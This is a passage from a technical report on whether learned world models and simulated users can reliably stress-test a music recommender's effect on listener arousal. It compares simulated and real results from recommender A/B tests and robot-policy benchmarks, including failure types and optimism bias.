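For arousal, AMRS has a mean squared error of 0.037. The square root is 0.19, so a typical prediction is off by about a fifth of the scale. An error that large could hide a large swing or make one appear that isn't there.

AMRS's errors also lean towards moderate predictions, because its developers trained it to minimise squared error, which favours a moderate prediction when the outcome is uncertain. Weather models trained the same way have this problem, and *GraphCast Skill and Systematic Biases in Indian Summer Monsoon Forecasts* (2026) attributes GraphCast's underprediction of extreme rainfall to it. Chan and colleagues likewise warn that their predictions may drift towards the average of the training data.

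The published accuracy gives a rough idea of how large this effect is in AMRS. The following calculation is an inference from their figures, and it assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning that when it predicts 0.60, listeners report 0.60 on average. If $Y$ is reported arousal and $\hat Y$ is the prediction, the errors of a calibrated model are uncorrelated with its predictions, so the variances add up:

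$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}(\hat Y) + \mathrm{Var}(Y - \hat Y) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{\mathrm{SD}(\hat Y)}{\mathrm{SD}(Y)} = \sqrt{R^2} = \sqrt{0.379} \approx 0.62$$

The predictions would therefore spread only about 62% as widely as the reports. That figure would be 44% if R² were one standard deviation below its average, and 75% if it were one above.

The predictions underrepresent extreme values the most. The error and R² together imply a standard deviation of about 0.24 for reported arousal and about 0.15 for the predictions. If both follow a bell curve, about 5% of reports are at least 0.40 above average, but only 0.4% of predictions are. A tester who counted extremes in the predictions would find fewer than a tenth of those in the reports.

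People use rating scales inconsistently, so part of the missing spread may not reflect real emotion. If this inconsistency explained half of the error variance, the predictions would spread about 74% as widely as people's actual feelings.

The calculation also describes sessions like those in the logs, but a new policy may choose songs for which the model's errors are quite different. The wide gap in predicted arousal between the Random and Greedy policies shows that the model can produce large differences when the songs are unusual. Predicted swings are probably too small in familiar situations, and robot simulators can also understate change. In unfamiliar situations, the predicted swings could be too small or too large.

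### Predicting a range of outcomes

The simplest correction is to stretch the predictions. Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud (2025), in *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*, do this for wealth estimates based on satellite images. They fit

$$\hat Y = kY + m + e$$

on data with known outcomes, where $k$ is below 1 if the predictions are too moderate, $m$ is a constant and $e$ is noise. Under this model, a policy that really raises wealth by $\tau$ appears to raise it by only $k\tau$. Dividing by $k$ corrects the average effect.

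Dividing by $k$ works better for averages than for extremes. For a calibrated model, $k$ equals R², so it would be about 0.38 for AMRS. Dividing by that would give the predictions a standard deviation of 0.40, far above the 0.24 of the real reports, and the test would raise many false alarms. The rescaled predictions would also be no better at identifying which listeners are at risk.

A better approach is to have the world model predict a distribution. It could give a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ for each outcome, and learn them with the standard loss

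$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma^2 + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

where $y$ is the reported arousal. The second term penalises misses, especially when the model was confident, and the first stops it from claiming to be uncertain about everything. Suppose the model predicts that a session will raise arousal by 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.19. The average looks harmless, but the chance of a rise above 0.40 is about 6%. Chan and colleagues list probabilistic models as future work.

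The tester can then draw outcomes from the distribution during the rollout, so that the policy sometimes has to respond to an unusually agitated listener. But drawing each one independently would create false swings. Even if a listener's expected arousal never changed, independent draws with a standard deviation of 0.19 would differ by more than 0.30 between 27% of consecutive songs. Real moods don't jump around like that, and much of the error probably comes from lasting differences between listeners. A more realistic model would be

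$$a_t = \mu_t + u + \varepsilon_t$$

where $u$ stays the same for the whole session and $\varepsilon_t$ changes with each song. The logs can show how large the two variations are together, but not how much belongs to each, because they contain only one report at the end.

An ensemble of world models can also help, because differences between their predictions show where the data are consistent with more than one outcome. But if each model predicts only a mean, they may all predict similar moderate outcomes, and averaging them won't recover the extreme ones.

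Weather forecasters have gone further with ensembles in which each member is a possible outcome. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) tests two such AI systems, with 56 and 64 members, on heat beyond past records. Their success is encouraging for predicting rare events, but the researchers say it isn't clear why these models do well or badly at extremes. One experiment they recommend is to remove extreme events from the training data, retrain the model and see whether it can still predict them. A recommender team could do the same with the sessions that had the largest net changes.

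Even these ensembles can be too narrow. In *Probabilistic Super-Resolution for Urban Micrometeorology via a Schrödinger Bridge* (2025), the 64-member ensembles from two models both varied less than their errors justified, a problem the paper describes as common for deep learning in meteorology. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) explores changes to the training loss that make forecasts of extremes more reliable. For AMRS, a basic check would be to collect the held-out sessions where the model predicts a 5% chance of a large rise and see whether about 5% of them had one.

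### Measuring mood more often

All of these methods need data from the middle of a session to show what happens between the first and last songs. Cheung and colleagues plan to rate agitation every five minutes for an hour after each episode begins, and to combine the ratings into an area under the curve. This area reflects both how severe agitation is and how long it lasts, but it can hide a brief peak, so a recommender team would also want the individual ratings. The trial also compares preferred music that moves from stimulating to relaxing with preferred music in random order, which could show whether a gradual change in arousal helps.

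Wellness users could provide some of this data if the app asked for their mood report after a randomly chosen song instead of always at the end. Each listener would still answer only once, but together the answers would cover every point in a session. For people who can't report their mood, trained observers could rate some supervised sessions.

Sensors are another option, and *Digital biomarkers for early agitation detection in dementia* names skin conductance and heart-rate variability as possible signs of rising arousal. But *Physiological Profiling of Agitation in Dementia*, based on 30 people, concludes that models need tailoring to groups or individual patients. In *RadioMe*, Street, Fernie and colleagues (2025) wanted a heart-rate monitor to start calming music when someone with dementia became stressed at home, but their attempt to collect data on agitation failed. When they installed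 the system for ten people, the music played at random times.

Watching behaviour also has limits, because someone who looks calm may be comfortable or may have withdrawn. Staff rated about 65% of Reyes-Consuelo and colleagues' sessions as calm, but the researchers counted a session as calm only if heart-rate variability agreed.

### Rises and falls

A fall in arousal from 0.80 to 0.30 may be just what a listener in sleep mode wants, while a rise from 0.30 to 0.80 would keep them awake. The largest excursion is 0.50 in both cases, so a tester also needs to measure each direction separately:

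$$\text{largest rise} = \max_{s<t}(a_t - a_s), \qquad \text{largest fall} = \max_{s<t}(a_s - a_t)$$

Rises in arousal are the main concern for calm and sleep modes and for agitated listeners, but falls can matter too. Street and colleagues point out that some symptoms of dementia, such as apathy, don't involve high arousal, and a listener who is already apathetic may not benefit from being calmed further.

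The DPO policy that Chan and colleagues tested used an arousal weight of +0.5 for every listener, although their formula allows weights from −1 to 1. With a weight of −0.5, the calmer song in the earlier two-song example would score higher, at 0.15 versus −0.10.

A negative weight would suit sleep, but it always rewards lower arousal, just as a positive one always rewards higher arousal. Focus may require a level in between. A penalty such as $-(\hat a - a^*)^2$ would reward the policy for getting close to the desired level, $a^*$. Russo and colleagues describe an earlier LUCID system that also worked towards a target. Listeners entered their current mood and a goal such as calm, and the system chose a sequence of songs to take them there.

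The histories that Chan and colleagues describe contain songs, feedback and mood reports, but not the listener's chosen mode. Unless the developers supply the mode some other way, the policy can only infer from past behaviour whether a session is meant for sleep or for energy. Calm and sleep sessions are therefore a good place to start looking for unsafe rises in arousal. The policy could cause these rises even if every prediction were correct, because its training rewarded higher arousal.

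## Do results in a learned simulator match results with real users and robots?

A predicted swing or collapse matters only if real people would respond roughly as the world model predicts. For AMRS this is still unknown, because no listener has heard the new policy's choices. Other teams have run their policies both in a learned simulator and with real users or robots. They mostly compared averages, such as how many artists new users pick or how often a robot finishes a task.

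### New users at YouTube Music

In September 2024, Hsu and colleagues published a comparison that follows one policy from simulation through a live experiment to launch. The policy decides which artists to show new YouTube Music users, who pick the ones they like. A simulated user selects or skips each artist, then continues or quits.

The researchers trained the simulated users on logs from the existing policy. They then tested a new policy, which favours artists that a model predicts the user will select. The table shows the change from the existing policy to the new one for one region and device type, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses.

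| Test | Users | Artists selected | Artists shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 200,000 simulated | +1.36% (−0.11 to 2.83) | −1.02% (−1.74 to −0.31) |
| Live experiment | about 134,000 | −0.76% (−5.05 to 3.04) | −1.25% (−3.57 to 1.07) |
| After launch | 500,000 | +1.17% (−0.03 to 2.36) | −0.78% (−1.15 to −0.41) |

For artists selected, the simulation came much closer to the launch result than the live experiment did. But all three intervals include zero, so the new policy may not have changed selections at all. The result for artists shown is stronger because the simulation predicted a small drop, the launch logs contain one, and both intervals are entirely below zero.

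The simulation's intervals are narrow, but they account only for random variation in which simulated users were sampled. Running more simulated users would narrow them further, even if all of those users differed from real users in the same way. The launch figures compare users before and after the change, which assumes that nothing else altered their behaviour in between.

Hsu and colleagues also tested how well their model predicted individual choices. It did so about as accurately in the launch logs (0.760) as in its own training data (0.763), which is useful evidence that it had learned something about users and not just about the old policy.

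The researchers also tested whether the simulation could rank similar policies. These policies balanced artists the user would probably select against artists from across the musical range, and one setting controlled how much variety counted. The researchers tried three values of this setting in a large live experiment, then split the data into three shorter periods to see what smaller experiments would have found.

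| Weight on variety | Simulated change in selections | Change in the full live experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | +0.07% (±3.42) | −0.12% (±1.88) |
| 0.05 | +0.84% (±3.16) | +0.75% (±1.22) |
| 0.2 | +2.35% (±3.32) | +0.79% (±1.98) |

The simulation ranked the three policies in the same order as the full experiment, while only one of the three shorter periods did. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a random order of three policies would match one time in six, and the top two differed by only 0.04 percentage points in the live data, far less than the margins of error. The simulated gain for the best policy was also three times the real one.

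To decide what to try on people, the team simulated three new versions of the model that predicts selections and picked the best, which had a simulated gain in selection rate of 1.15% (−1.71 to 4.01). In a live experiment the gain was 2.06% (0.20 to 3.92), and YouTube Music launched that version. A simulator can be useful for this even if its numbers are rough, because the live experiment still catches a bad choice.

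Hsu and colleagues say that trusting such forecasts requires training data with a reasonable variety of behaviour and a new policy that is not radically different from the policies that produced the data. They judge that their own tests met both conditions.

AMRS only partly meets these conditions. The second may roughly hold for the DPO policy, which stays near a copy of the production policy, but it clearly fails for Greedy. The first is harder to meet in a stress test, because the tester chooses histories that are rare or absent in the logs. Accurate forecasts for typical new users at YouTube Music are therefore only indirect evidence about a listener who starts a session extremely agitated.

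### Simulated users against past A/B tests

A company that has run many A/B tests can replay them in a simulator and check whether the simulated results lead to the same conclusions. Bougie, Marconi and colleagues did this in *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) with 55 past experiments from a large food recommendation platform. Their simulator, ContextSim, uses a language model to play each user. ContextSim infers a personality from the user's record and generates a daily schedule, which supplies a place, a purpose and a budget for each visit to the app.

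Each past experiment compared several recommendation strategies on thousands of user sessions. The researchers created one simulated user for every real one and gave it only information from before the experiment, because a simulator with access to later data could repeat the results. They then estimated the average number of pages users visited under each strategy and calculated the Spearman correlation between these estimates and the real figures. Spearman correlation compares rank orders, so it is 1 if the simulated and real outcomes have the same order, whatever their sizes.

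ContextSim had a higher correlation than the other simulators in the comparison, and the differences were statistically significant, but this doesn't show that it is good enough to replace a live test. Some experiments probably involved more active users than others, and a simulator could achieve a high correlation across the 55 experiments by ranking those groups correctly, without predicting which strategy won within each experiment. For a release decision, the share of experiments in which the simulator predicted the winning strategy would be more useful.

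The researchers also used ContextSim to choose settings for a recommender, deployed them, and measured how real users responded. The average viewing ratio rose from 0.521 with the original settings to 0.589, and satisfaction rose from 3.82 to 4.24. Settings chosen by a standard accuracy score on logged data reached only 0.535 and 3.86. The researchers report no margins of error, but the test is close to how a developer would use a simulator.

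*UserArena* (October 2026) took the opposite approach and tried eight simulators on a single A/B test. The test compared two ways of ranking products on a large Asian shopping platform. Each simulator received the same 10,000 users, half for each ranking policy, and the same catalogue. The researchers measured clicks per page view and divided the simulated difference between the policies by the real one:

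$$\text{effect ratio} = \frac{\text{CTR}^{\text{sim}}_{\text{new}} - \text{CTR}^{\text{sim}}_{\text{old}}}{\text{CTR}^{\text{real}}_{\text{new}} - \text{CTR}^{\text{real}}_{\text{old}}}$$

CTR is the click-through rate. A ratio of 1 means the simulator got the size of the difference exactly right. The next table compares this ratio with a more familiar measure, how often each simulator predicted a real shopper's next action, averaged over types of action. It covers the five simulators that their developers had trained for shopping.

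| Simulator | Accuracy on the next action | Effect ratio |
|---|---|---|
| OPTD | 32.0% | 0.713 |
| Customer-R1 | 31.1% | 0.191 |
| STA | 29.0% | 0.297 |
| AlignUSER | 25.0% | 0.020 |
| Shop-R1 | 19.0% | 0.162 |

OPTD and Customer-R1 predicted the next action almost equally well, but OPTD reproduced nearly four times as much of the real difference. Shop-R1 was the least accurate of the five at predicting the next action, yet it reproduced eight times as much of the difference as AlignUSER. Accuracy on logged behaviour is therefore a poor guide to whether a simulator can distinguish between two policies, and most of the evidence for AMRS's world model is accuracy of this sort.

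A small general-purpose language model without extra training had a ratio of 0.004, meaning that the two policies were practically the same in its simulation. Two much larger models, GPT-6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna, overstated the difference, with ratios of 1.576 and 2.154, so using a more capable model evidently doesn't guarantee a difference of the right size.

All eight simulators favoured the policy that won in reality. But with only two policies, picking at random would be right half the time, and the smallest ratios are so close to zero that their direction may be due to chance. *UserArena* gives no margins of error for the ratios, and its researchers developed OPTD themselves. The spread still matters for safety testing, because if a simulator reproduces only 2% of a real effect, a policy that does substantial harm will look almost identical to one that does none.

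### Robot policies in generated video

Robotics researchers have an advantage over recommender teams because they can repeat a simulated test on a real robot, with the same objects and instruction, and see whether it succeeds. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) did this for Google DeepMind in more than 1,600 real trials, reported in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*.

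Their world model is Veo 2, a video generator, trained further on robot recordings. The model takes pictures from the robot's four cameras and the robot's planned movements, and generates the video that should follow. The policy uses that video to plan the next movements, so the two form the same kind of loop as a music policy and a simulated listener.

The researchers compared eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot on five tasks, such as putting grapes into one compartment of a box. They used 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and some of the instructions had typing errors or were in another language. Each simulated episode lasted eight seconds. People watched the videos and marked each attempt as a success or a failure.

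The simulator ranked the policies accurately, and its predicted success rates rose and fell with the real ones. But the predicted rates were lower than the real ones. One likely reason is that the video model makes mistakes when the gripper touches things, especially small objects. In one example, a new object appeared while the robot was handling another. Mistakes like this can make an attempt fail in the simulator when it would have succeeded on the real robot.

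An error in this direction is fairly safe for a robot developer, who might reject a good policy but is less likely to release a bad one. The probable error in AMRS is more dangerous, because underestimating arousal swings would let a bad policy pass.

To measure ranking errors, Choromanski and colleagues use the mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV. For each policy, it finds the largest real gap between that policy and any other that the simulator put on the wrong side of it, then averages these gaps over all $n$ policies:

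$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j}\;|R_i - R_j|\cdot\mathbf{1}\big[(\hat R_i < \hat R_j) \ne (R_i < R_j)\big]$$

$R$ is a real success rate and $\hat R$ a predicted one. Suppose three policies really succeed 80%, 75% and 40% of the time. If the simulator swaps the ranking of the first two, the MMRV is (0.05 + 0.05 + 0)/3, or about 0.03. If it swaps the last two, the MMRV is about 0.23. The metric suits release decisions because confusing two nearly equal policies does little harm.

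### Edited scenes and unsafe behaviour

The same study also comes closer to a stress test than any of the recommender comparisons. The researchers used an image editor to alter the first picture of a scene, generated the other camera views to match, and ran the policy from there. This is the robotic equivalent of a perturbed history. They added a coloured cloth as a background, a small soft toy, a large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object that the robot had to handle. They then built matching scenes in the real world.

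For the strongest policy, the simulator predicted that the toys would matter least, the background more, and the unfamiliar object most. The real trials broadly matched these predictions. The Pearson correlation between predicted and real success rates, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line, was 0.86. The MMRV was 0.06, and any value above zero means that the simulator put at least one pair of changes in the wrong order. If it reversed only one pair among the four changes, the real success rates for that pair must have differed by about 12 percentage points.

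The correlation of 0.86 is also based on only four changes. A standard calculation gives a 95% interval of roughly −0.58 to 0.997, so the figure alone is almost no evidence. The researchers also compared five policies under each kind of change, which adds support. Predicted and real success rates correlated closely for the backgrounds and toys, but less so for the unfamiliar objects, where every policy did badly and there was little difference between policies to detect.

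The videos also showed how the policy failed. When the instruction was to put an unfamiliar pink brush in a bowl, the robot reached for a familiar banana instead. Even if the predicted failure rate is wrong, a developer can use that information, for example by collecting more training data with new objects.

For the safety tests, the researchers generated scenes that contained a hazard, such as a knife or a person's hand, together with an instruction that didn't mention it. They used a language model to discard scenes where the picture or the instruction alone was enough to determine what was safe. They also avoided plainly dangerous instructions, such as pouring bleach on an electronic device, because a filter could block those without running the policy.

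They describe two unsafe behaviours that they first saw in the simulator and then reproduced with a real robot and props:

- Told "Quick, grab the red block!", the robot moved its gripper to the block and touched a human hand beside it.
- Told to close a laptop, the robot shut the lid on a pair of scissors, which could have broken the screen.

These two cases show that a learned simulator can reveal a real hazard before anyone is exposed to it, but not how often it does. Calculating the method's failure rate would require knowing how many predicted hazards the researchers tried to reproduce and how many of those didn't occur on the real robot. It would also require a search for hazards that the simulator missed. *DreamTest*, by comparison, ran every set-up it proposed and confirmed between 24% and 43% of them as new failures.

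A music team can't copy the last step, because no prop can stand in for a distressed listener.

### Results from a shared robot leaderboard

Two studies from 2026 report even higher correlations. Both use RoboArena, a public leaderboard that ranks robot policies by their performance in real trials at many sites.

In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran eight policies in a video world model, starting from the opening images of RoboArena trials and giving each attempt 30 seconds. GPT-4o, a language model, then scored 4,186 generated videos from 0 to 5. The average scores had Pearson and Spearman correlations of 0.989 and 0.970 with the real leaderboard. The evaluation took about 100 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

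The scoring rules account for part of this success. A simple pass or fail can't distinguish a policy's mistake from a mistake in the video, such as an object vanishing from the robot's grip. Jeon and colleagues therefore give partial credit to a robot that reached the right object before the video went wrong. The correlation depends on this choice and on the judge:

| Judge | Pearson correlation using 0–5 scores | Pearson correlation using success rates |
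|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.989 | 0.901 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.944 | 0.876 |

All four figures are high, but 0.989 is the highest. The researchers compared scoring methods on the same leaderboard they used to calculate this headline figure, so it might well be lower for a new set of policies.

Jeon and colleagues also edited 175 opening pictures to look like eight places where large-scale robot testing isn't feasible, including a spacecraft, a mine tunnel and a nuclear facility, and kept 746 of the edited scenes. Scores in these scenes still correlated with the leaderboard at 0.970. They take this as a sign that the method could be used to evaluate policies before deployment in such places. But the leaderboard records how the robots did in ordinary rooms, and no robot was tested in a real mine or spacecraft. The correlation would also be high if the new backgrounds barely affected the simulated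 robots, even if a real mine would affect real robots.

A recommender team could make the same mistake. If policies rank in the same order for extremely agitated listeners in simulation as for ordinary listeners in reality, the world model may be ignoring the agitation. The matching order isn't evidence that the simulated agitated listeners are realistic.

Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, tested HF-WM, a world model trained partly on altered actions so that it would represent failures better. They chose six policies from RoboArena and 90 matched sessions for each. GPT-5 judged success from the generated videos. The predicted success rates correlated with the real ones at 0.983, and the MMRV was 0.002. With six policies, an MMRV that low means the simulator can't have reversed the ranking of any two whose real success rates differed by more than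 about 0.75 percentage points.

This test is easier than RoboWorld's in one respect. HF-WM receives the opening picture and the session's whole sequence of actions, so the policy apparently doesn't react to the generated video. If a cup drifts slightly out of place in the video, the error can't change the robot's later actions. The musical equivalent would be to predict how a person felt from the five songs a policy actually played them. Success would show that the world model predicts responses well, but in a stress test the policy must also choose new songs in response to those predictions.

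Since both studies draw their policies from the same leaderboard, they aren't fully independent confirmations of each other.

### What a high correlation over a few policies means

A correlation of 0.98 or 0.99 over six or eight policies is unlikely to be luck. Eight policies can be put in 40,320 orders, so a simulator that ranked them at random would almost never come close to the right order. The standard calculation gives a 95% interval of about 0.94 to 0.998 for Jeon and colleagues' best result and 0.85 to 0.998 for Tu and colleagues'. The calculation assumes the policies are a random sample of those a developer might want to test, which is doubtful for policies from a public leaderboard.

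A simulator's predictions can correlate strongly with real results and still be wrong. Suppose four policies really succeed 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the time, and a simulator predicts 5%, 15%, 25% and 35%. The points lie on a straight line, so the correlation is 1. But a developer who relied on these predictions and required a 50% success rate would reject all four, including the two that meet the standard.

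A guardrail on arousal uses an absolute limit, so a simulator that only ranks policies correctly isn't enough to check it. Such a simulator can identify which of two policies causes larger swings, but not whether either exceeds 0.30. With real results from several policies, a developer could fit a line between predicted and real values and use it to correct the predictions, but LUCID's logs come from a single production policy, which isn't enough.

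The correlation also depends on how different the policies are. If a simulator's errors are unrelated to the real scores, then

$$r = \frac{\sigma_{\text{real}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{real}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{error}}^2}}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{real}}$ is the standard deviation of the policies' real scores and $\sigma_{\text{error}}$ that of the simulator's errors. If the real scores vary by 20 percentage points and the errors by 3, the correlation is 0.989. If the same simulator has to compare policies whose real scores vary by only 2 points, it falls to 0.55. For two policies exactly 2 points apart, and with errors that follow a bell curve, the simulator would pick the better one only about 68% of the time.

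Robot leaderboards are closer to the first case because they include both strong and weak policies. A company deciding whether to replace its production policy with an improved version is usually closer to the second. At YouTube Music, for example, the differences were around 1%. AMRS may also be closer to the second case, since DPO's predicted valence is only 4.0% higher than Copycat's. A developer needs to test a simulator on pairs of similar policies to learn whether it can be used for that kind of decision.

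Finally, these correlations compare averages, while a stress test is meant to find particular histories that lead to harm. Suppose one policy fails in 10 of 100 sessions and another in 30, and a simulator predicts 10 and 30 failures but places them all in the wrong sessions. It would rank the policies correctly and get both success rates right, but every failure it reported would be a false alarm, and it would miss every real one. A developer can check for this by running the simulator and the real system from the same starting points, as Tu and colleagues' matched sessions allow, and counting how often the two agree on whether a session fails.

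## Do learned simulators reproduce the ways policies fail?

A simulator can correctly predict that a session will fail but get the cause wrong. Suppose a music policy leaves a listener agitated. In the simulator, the cause is a song that the policy played three times, but a loud march upset the real listener. A developer who trusted the simulator would limit repeats, and the policy would still play the march. To help fix a policy, a stress test has to reproduce the kind of failure that occurs in the real system, at the same point in the session and under the same conditions.

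*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven robot world models on these three points. In one example, a robot is supposed to put a cloth in a basket. In the reference run it picks up the cloth and drops it, while in the world model it tries to pick up the basket. Both attempts fail, but the robot needs a better grip to fix the first failure and a better understanding of the task to fix the second.

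### The kind of failure and the point where it happens

Most of the results use RoboTwin, a conventional physics simulator of a two-armed robot, in place of reality. The researchers ran five policies 50 times on each of 20 tasks. They then started each world model from the same opening pictures and let the same policies act inside it. Two experts labelled every failed run. In a planning failure, the robot chose the wrong object or did things in the wrong order, and in an execution failure, it tried the right thing but failed to carry it out, for example by dropping a mug.

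With $f$ for the share of all runs that end in a given kind of failure, the error for one policy on one task is

$$\text{type error} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\big|f^{\text{ref}}_{\text{plan}} - f^{\text{wm}}_{\text{plan}}\big| + \big|f^{\text{ref}}_{\text{exec}} - f^{\text{wm}}_{\text{exec}}\big|\Big)$$

Suppose a policy has planning failures in 10% of its runs and execution failures in 40%, but in a world model the rates are 30% and 20%. The success rate is 50% in both, so comparing success rates would not reveal the mismatch. The type error is 20 percentage points because the world model's rate for each type of failure is off by that amount.

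The experts also recorded the stage at which each run went wrong, such as reaching, grasping or placing. The stage error adds up the differences across a task's stages, so it ranges from 0 to 2.

The table shows the type error and three correlations. Each correlation measures whether the policies that did better in RoboTwin also did better in the world model. The researchers calculated it across the five policies within each task, then averaged over tasks.

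| World model | Type error (points) | Correlation of success rates | Correlation of failure types | Correlation of failure stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin, run again | 6.1 | 0.942 | 0.814 | 0.903 |
| DW05 | 15.9 | 0.597 | 0.402 | 0.052 |
| Ctrl-World | 17.1 | 0.173 | 0.191 | 0.095 |
| GE-Sim | 18.4 | 0.260 | 0.239 | −0.004 |
| A2World | 21.1 | 0.043 | 0.134 | −0.061 |
| DreamDojo | 22.4 | −0.307 | −0.102 | −0.123 |
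| BWM | 23.6 | 0.039 | 0.011 | 0.045 |
| Cosmos | 33.5 | −0.083 | 0.023 | −0.046 |

The first row compares two separate batches of runs in RoboTwin. A policy doesn't fail in exactly the same way twice, so this row shows roughly how well a perfect simulator would score. All seven world models score far worse. DW05 predicts somewhat which policies succeed more often, but hardly predicts which policies fail at which stage. The stage error is 0.633 for the best world model, compared with 0.094 for the repeat run.

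These success-rate correlations are also far below those in robot leaderboard studies, which report 0.98 or higher. One likely reason is that those studies averaged each policy's score over many scenes before comparing, which smooths out errors on individual tasks. They also tested different world models.

In a task where the robot had to sort blocks by size, a policy called FastWAM failed while grasping the small block in 66% of its RoboTwin runs and while placing a block in 16%. In DreamDojo the figures were 6% and 46%, so a developer relying on DreamDojo would have worked on placing when the main problem was grasping. BWM reproduced the 66% exactly, but its correlation for stages over all tasks was only 0.045, so one accurate case is little reason to trust a model on the next.

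Zhang and colleagues also compared six of the models with 400 runs of a real humanoid robot that swept up trash and collected clothes. The type errors were somewhat smaller, at 9.2 to 23.6 points. But the most accurate model for one task wasn't the most accurate for the other, and without a repeat run, it's unclear how much of the error was due to chance.

### The conditions that turn success into failure

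A stress test also has to find where a policy stops working. In the music example, that point might be the starting arousal above which a session leaves the listener overexcited. If the true value is 0.70 and the world model's estimate is 0.90, the test will pass a policy that is unsafe for listeners who start between those values.

To look for such boundaries in RoboTwin, the researchers moved, turned or resized one object in small steps and ran the policy ten times at each step. They chose 60 pairs of neighbouring set-ups where the success rate differed by at least 30 points, then ran both set-ups again with new random seeds in case the gaps were luck. With $S$ for a success rate and $B$ for the set of pairs, the measures are

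$$\Delta = S(x_i) - S(x_j), \qquad \text{order accuracy} = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{B}\mathbf{1}\big[\Delta_{\text{ref}}\,\Delta_{\text{wm}} > 0\big], \qquad \text{gap error} = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{B}\big|\Delta_{\text{ref}} - \Delta_{\text{wm}}\big|$$

Order accuracy is the share of pairs where the world model correctly predicts which set-up is harder. A prediction of no change counts as wrong. Gap error is how far the predicted change is from the actual change.

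The best order accuracy of any world model was 68.5% for moved objects, 59.0% for turned ones and 75.8% for resized ones, while repeat runs in RoboTwin scored 95% to 100%. The world models' lowest gap errors were 46 to 50 points, compared with 2 points or less for the repeat runs.

In one pair, a robot had to adjust a bottle. Turning the bottle from −60° to −80° cut the policy's success rate in RoboTwin from 100% to 0%. Four of the world models predicted a rise, one predicted no change, and the other two predicted a drop of only 20 points, or two runs out of ten.

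The seven world models understated the size of the change in 400 of 420 comparisons across 60 pairs. These comparisons aren't independent, because all seven models were tested on the same pairs. The researchers also chose pairs with large changes, and no model can overstate a fall from 100% to 0%. The result therefore shows that these models understate sharp drops in reliability, which is a problem for stress testing, but it doesn't show that they also understate small effects.

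The models were weak on different kinds of change. Ctrl-World had the highest order accuracy on resized objects but only 35.9% on turned ones, while GE-Sim had the highest on turned objects but only 42.4% on resized ones. A music team would have to check each kind of altered history separately, because a world model that predicts well from an extreme starting mood may still predict badly when ratings are missing.

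A world model can also miss a boundary by predicting too many failures. In LIBERO, a simulator of a one-armed robot, turning a book from 40° to 50° cut success from 100% to 70%. Three of the models predicted 0% success at both angles, so a developer using them would not learn that the policy fails more often at 50°. The highest order accuracy on LIBERO was only 17.5%.

### Optimism bias

*WorldFailBench* changes the scene and lets the policy react. A more direct test is to change the action into one that should fail. *MIRABENCH* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *optimism bias* for a world model's tendency to predict success anyway. For example, if a robot is carrying an apple to a crate and its command opens its hand halfway there, a model with this bias still generates a video in which the apple reaches the crate.

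Let $a^-$ be an altered action that should fail, $\hat v^-$ the video that the model generates for it, and $v^{*-}$ what would really happen. $Y$ is 1 if a video shows the robot reaching goal $g$ and 0 otherwise. Optimism bias is then

$$\text{OB}(W) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,Y(\hat v^-, g)\;\big|\;Y(v^{*-}, g) = 0\,\big]$$

It is 0 if the model predicts failure every time it should, and 1 if it always predicts success.

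The researchers started from successful robot movements and altered them in six ways:

- a weak grip, with the hand's commands halved from 40% of the way through
- an early release, with the hand almost fully relaxed while it carries the object
- a slip, with the hand's movements running ahead of the arm's so that it opens too soon
- shaking arms during contact
- wrists bent by about 46° during the grasp
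- an overshoot, with the arm's movement 30% too large

Some video models take written instructions instead of motor commands, so the researchers described the same faults in words, such as a grip of only 0.1 newton. For each of the 12 configurations they tested, the table shows how often it completed the task when given a normal action, and its optimism bias (100% minus the published score for resisting bias). "GR1" marks models trained further on recordings of a GR-1 humanoid robot.

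| World model | Input | Tasks completed with normal actions | Optimism bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo, 2 billion parameters | motor commands | 14% | 51.3% |
| DreamDojo-GR1, 2 billion | motor commands | 92% | 76.9% |
| DreamDojo, 14 billion | motor commands | 18% | 87.2% |
| DreamDojo-GR1, 14 billion | motor commands | 92% | 87.2% |
| Cosmos-GR1, 2 billion | motor commands | 68% | 82.5% |
| Cosmos-GR1, 14 billion | motor commands | 54% | 84.6% |
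| Cosmos-GR1, 14 billion | text | 76% | 69.2% |
| Wan 2.1, 14 billion | text | 58% | 12.8% |
| Wan 2.2, 5 billion | text | 92% | 43.6% |
| Happy Horse | text | 96% | 43.6% |
| WanX | text | 70% | 53.8% |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | text | 100% | 64.1% |

Kling completed every task when the action was normal, but its bias was 64.1%, so a model can evidently be good at showing success and still be poor at showing failure.

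The scores measure something slightly different from the formula. The researchers counted a case as biased if an AI judge, comparing late frames from the normal and altered videos, usually found the object in the same place. The larger DreamDojo without GR1 training completed only 18% of tasks even with normal actions, so most of its 87.2% score probably reflects altered commands that made no visible difference, rather than false success. That is still a serious fault, because a simulator that barely responds to an action can't reveal the harm the action does.

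The table's percentages are uncertain for other reasons too. The judge agreed with human labels 87.8% of the time overall but caught only a third of the biased cases from Happy Horse, so Happy Horse's true bias may be higher than the table shows. Each percentage also appears to be based on only 39 or 40 cases, which would mean a margin of error of roughly 10 to 16 points. Finally, the researchers assumed that every altered action would fail, but a weak grip might sometimes hold a light object.

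Yang and colleagues trace the bias to training data made up mostly of successful demonstrations. They suggest that a model learns what usually happens in a scene and gives too little weight to the action:

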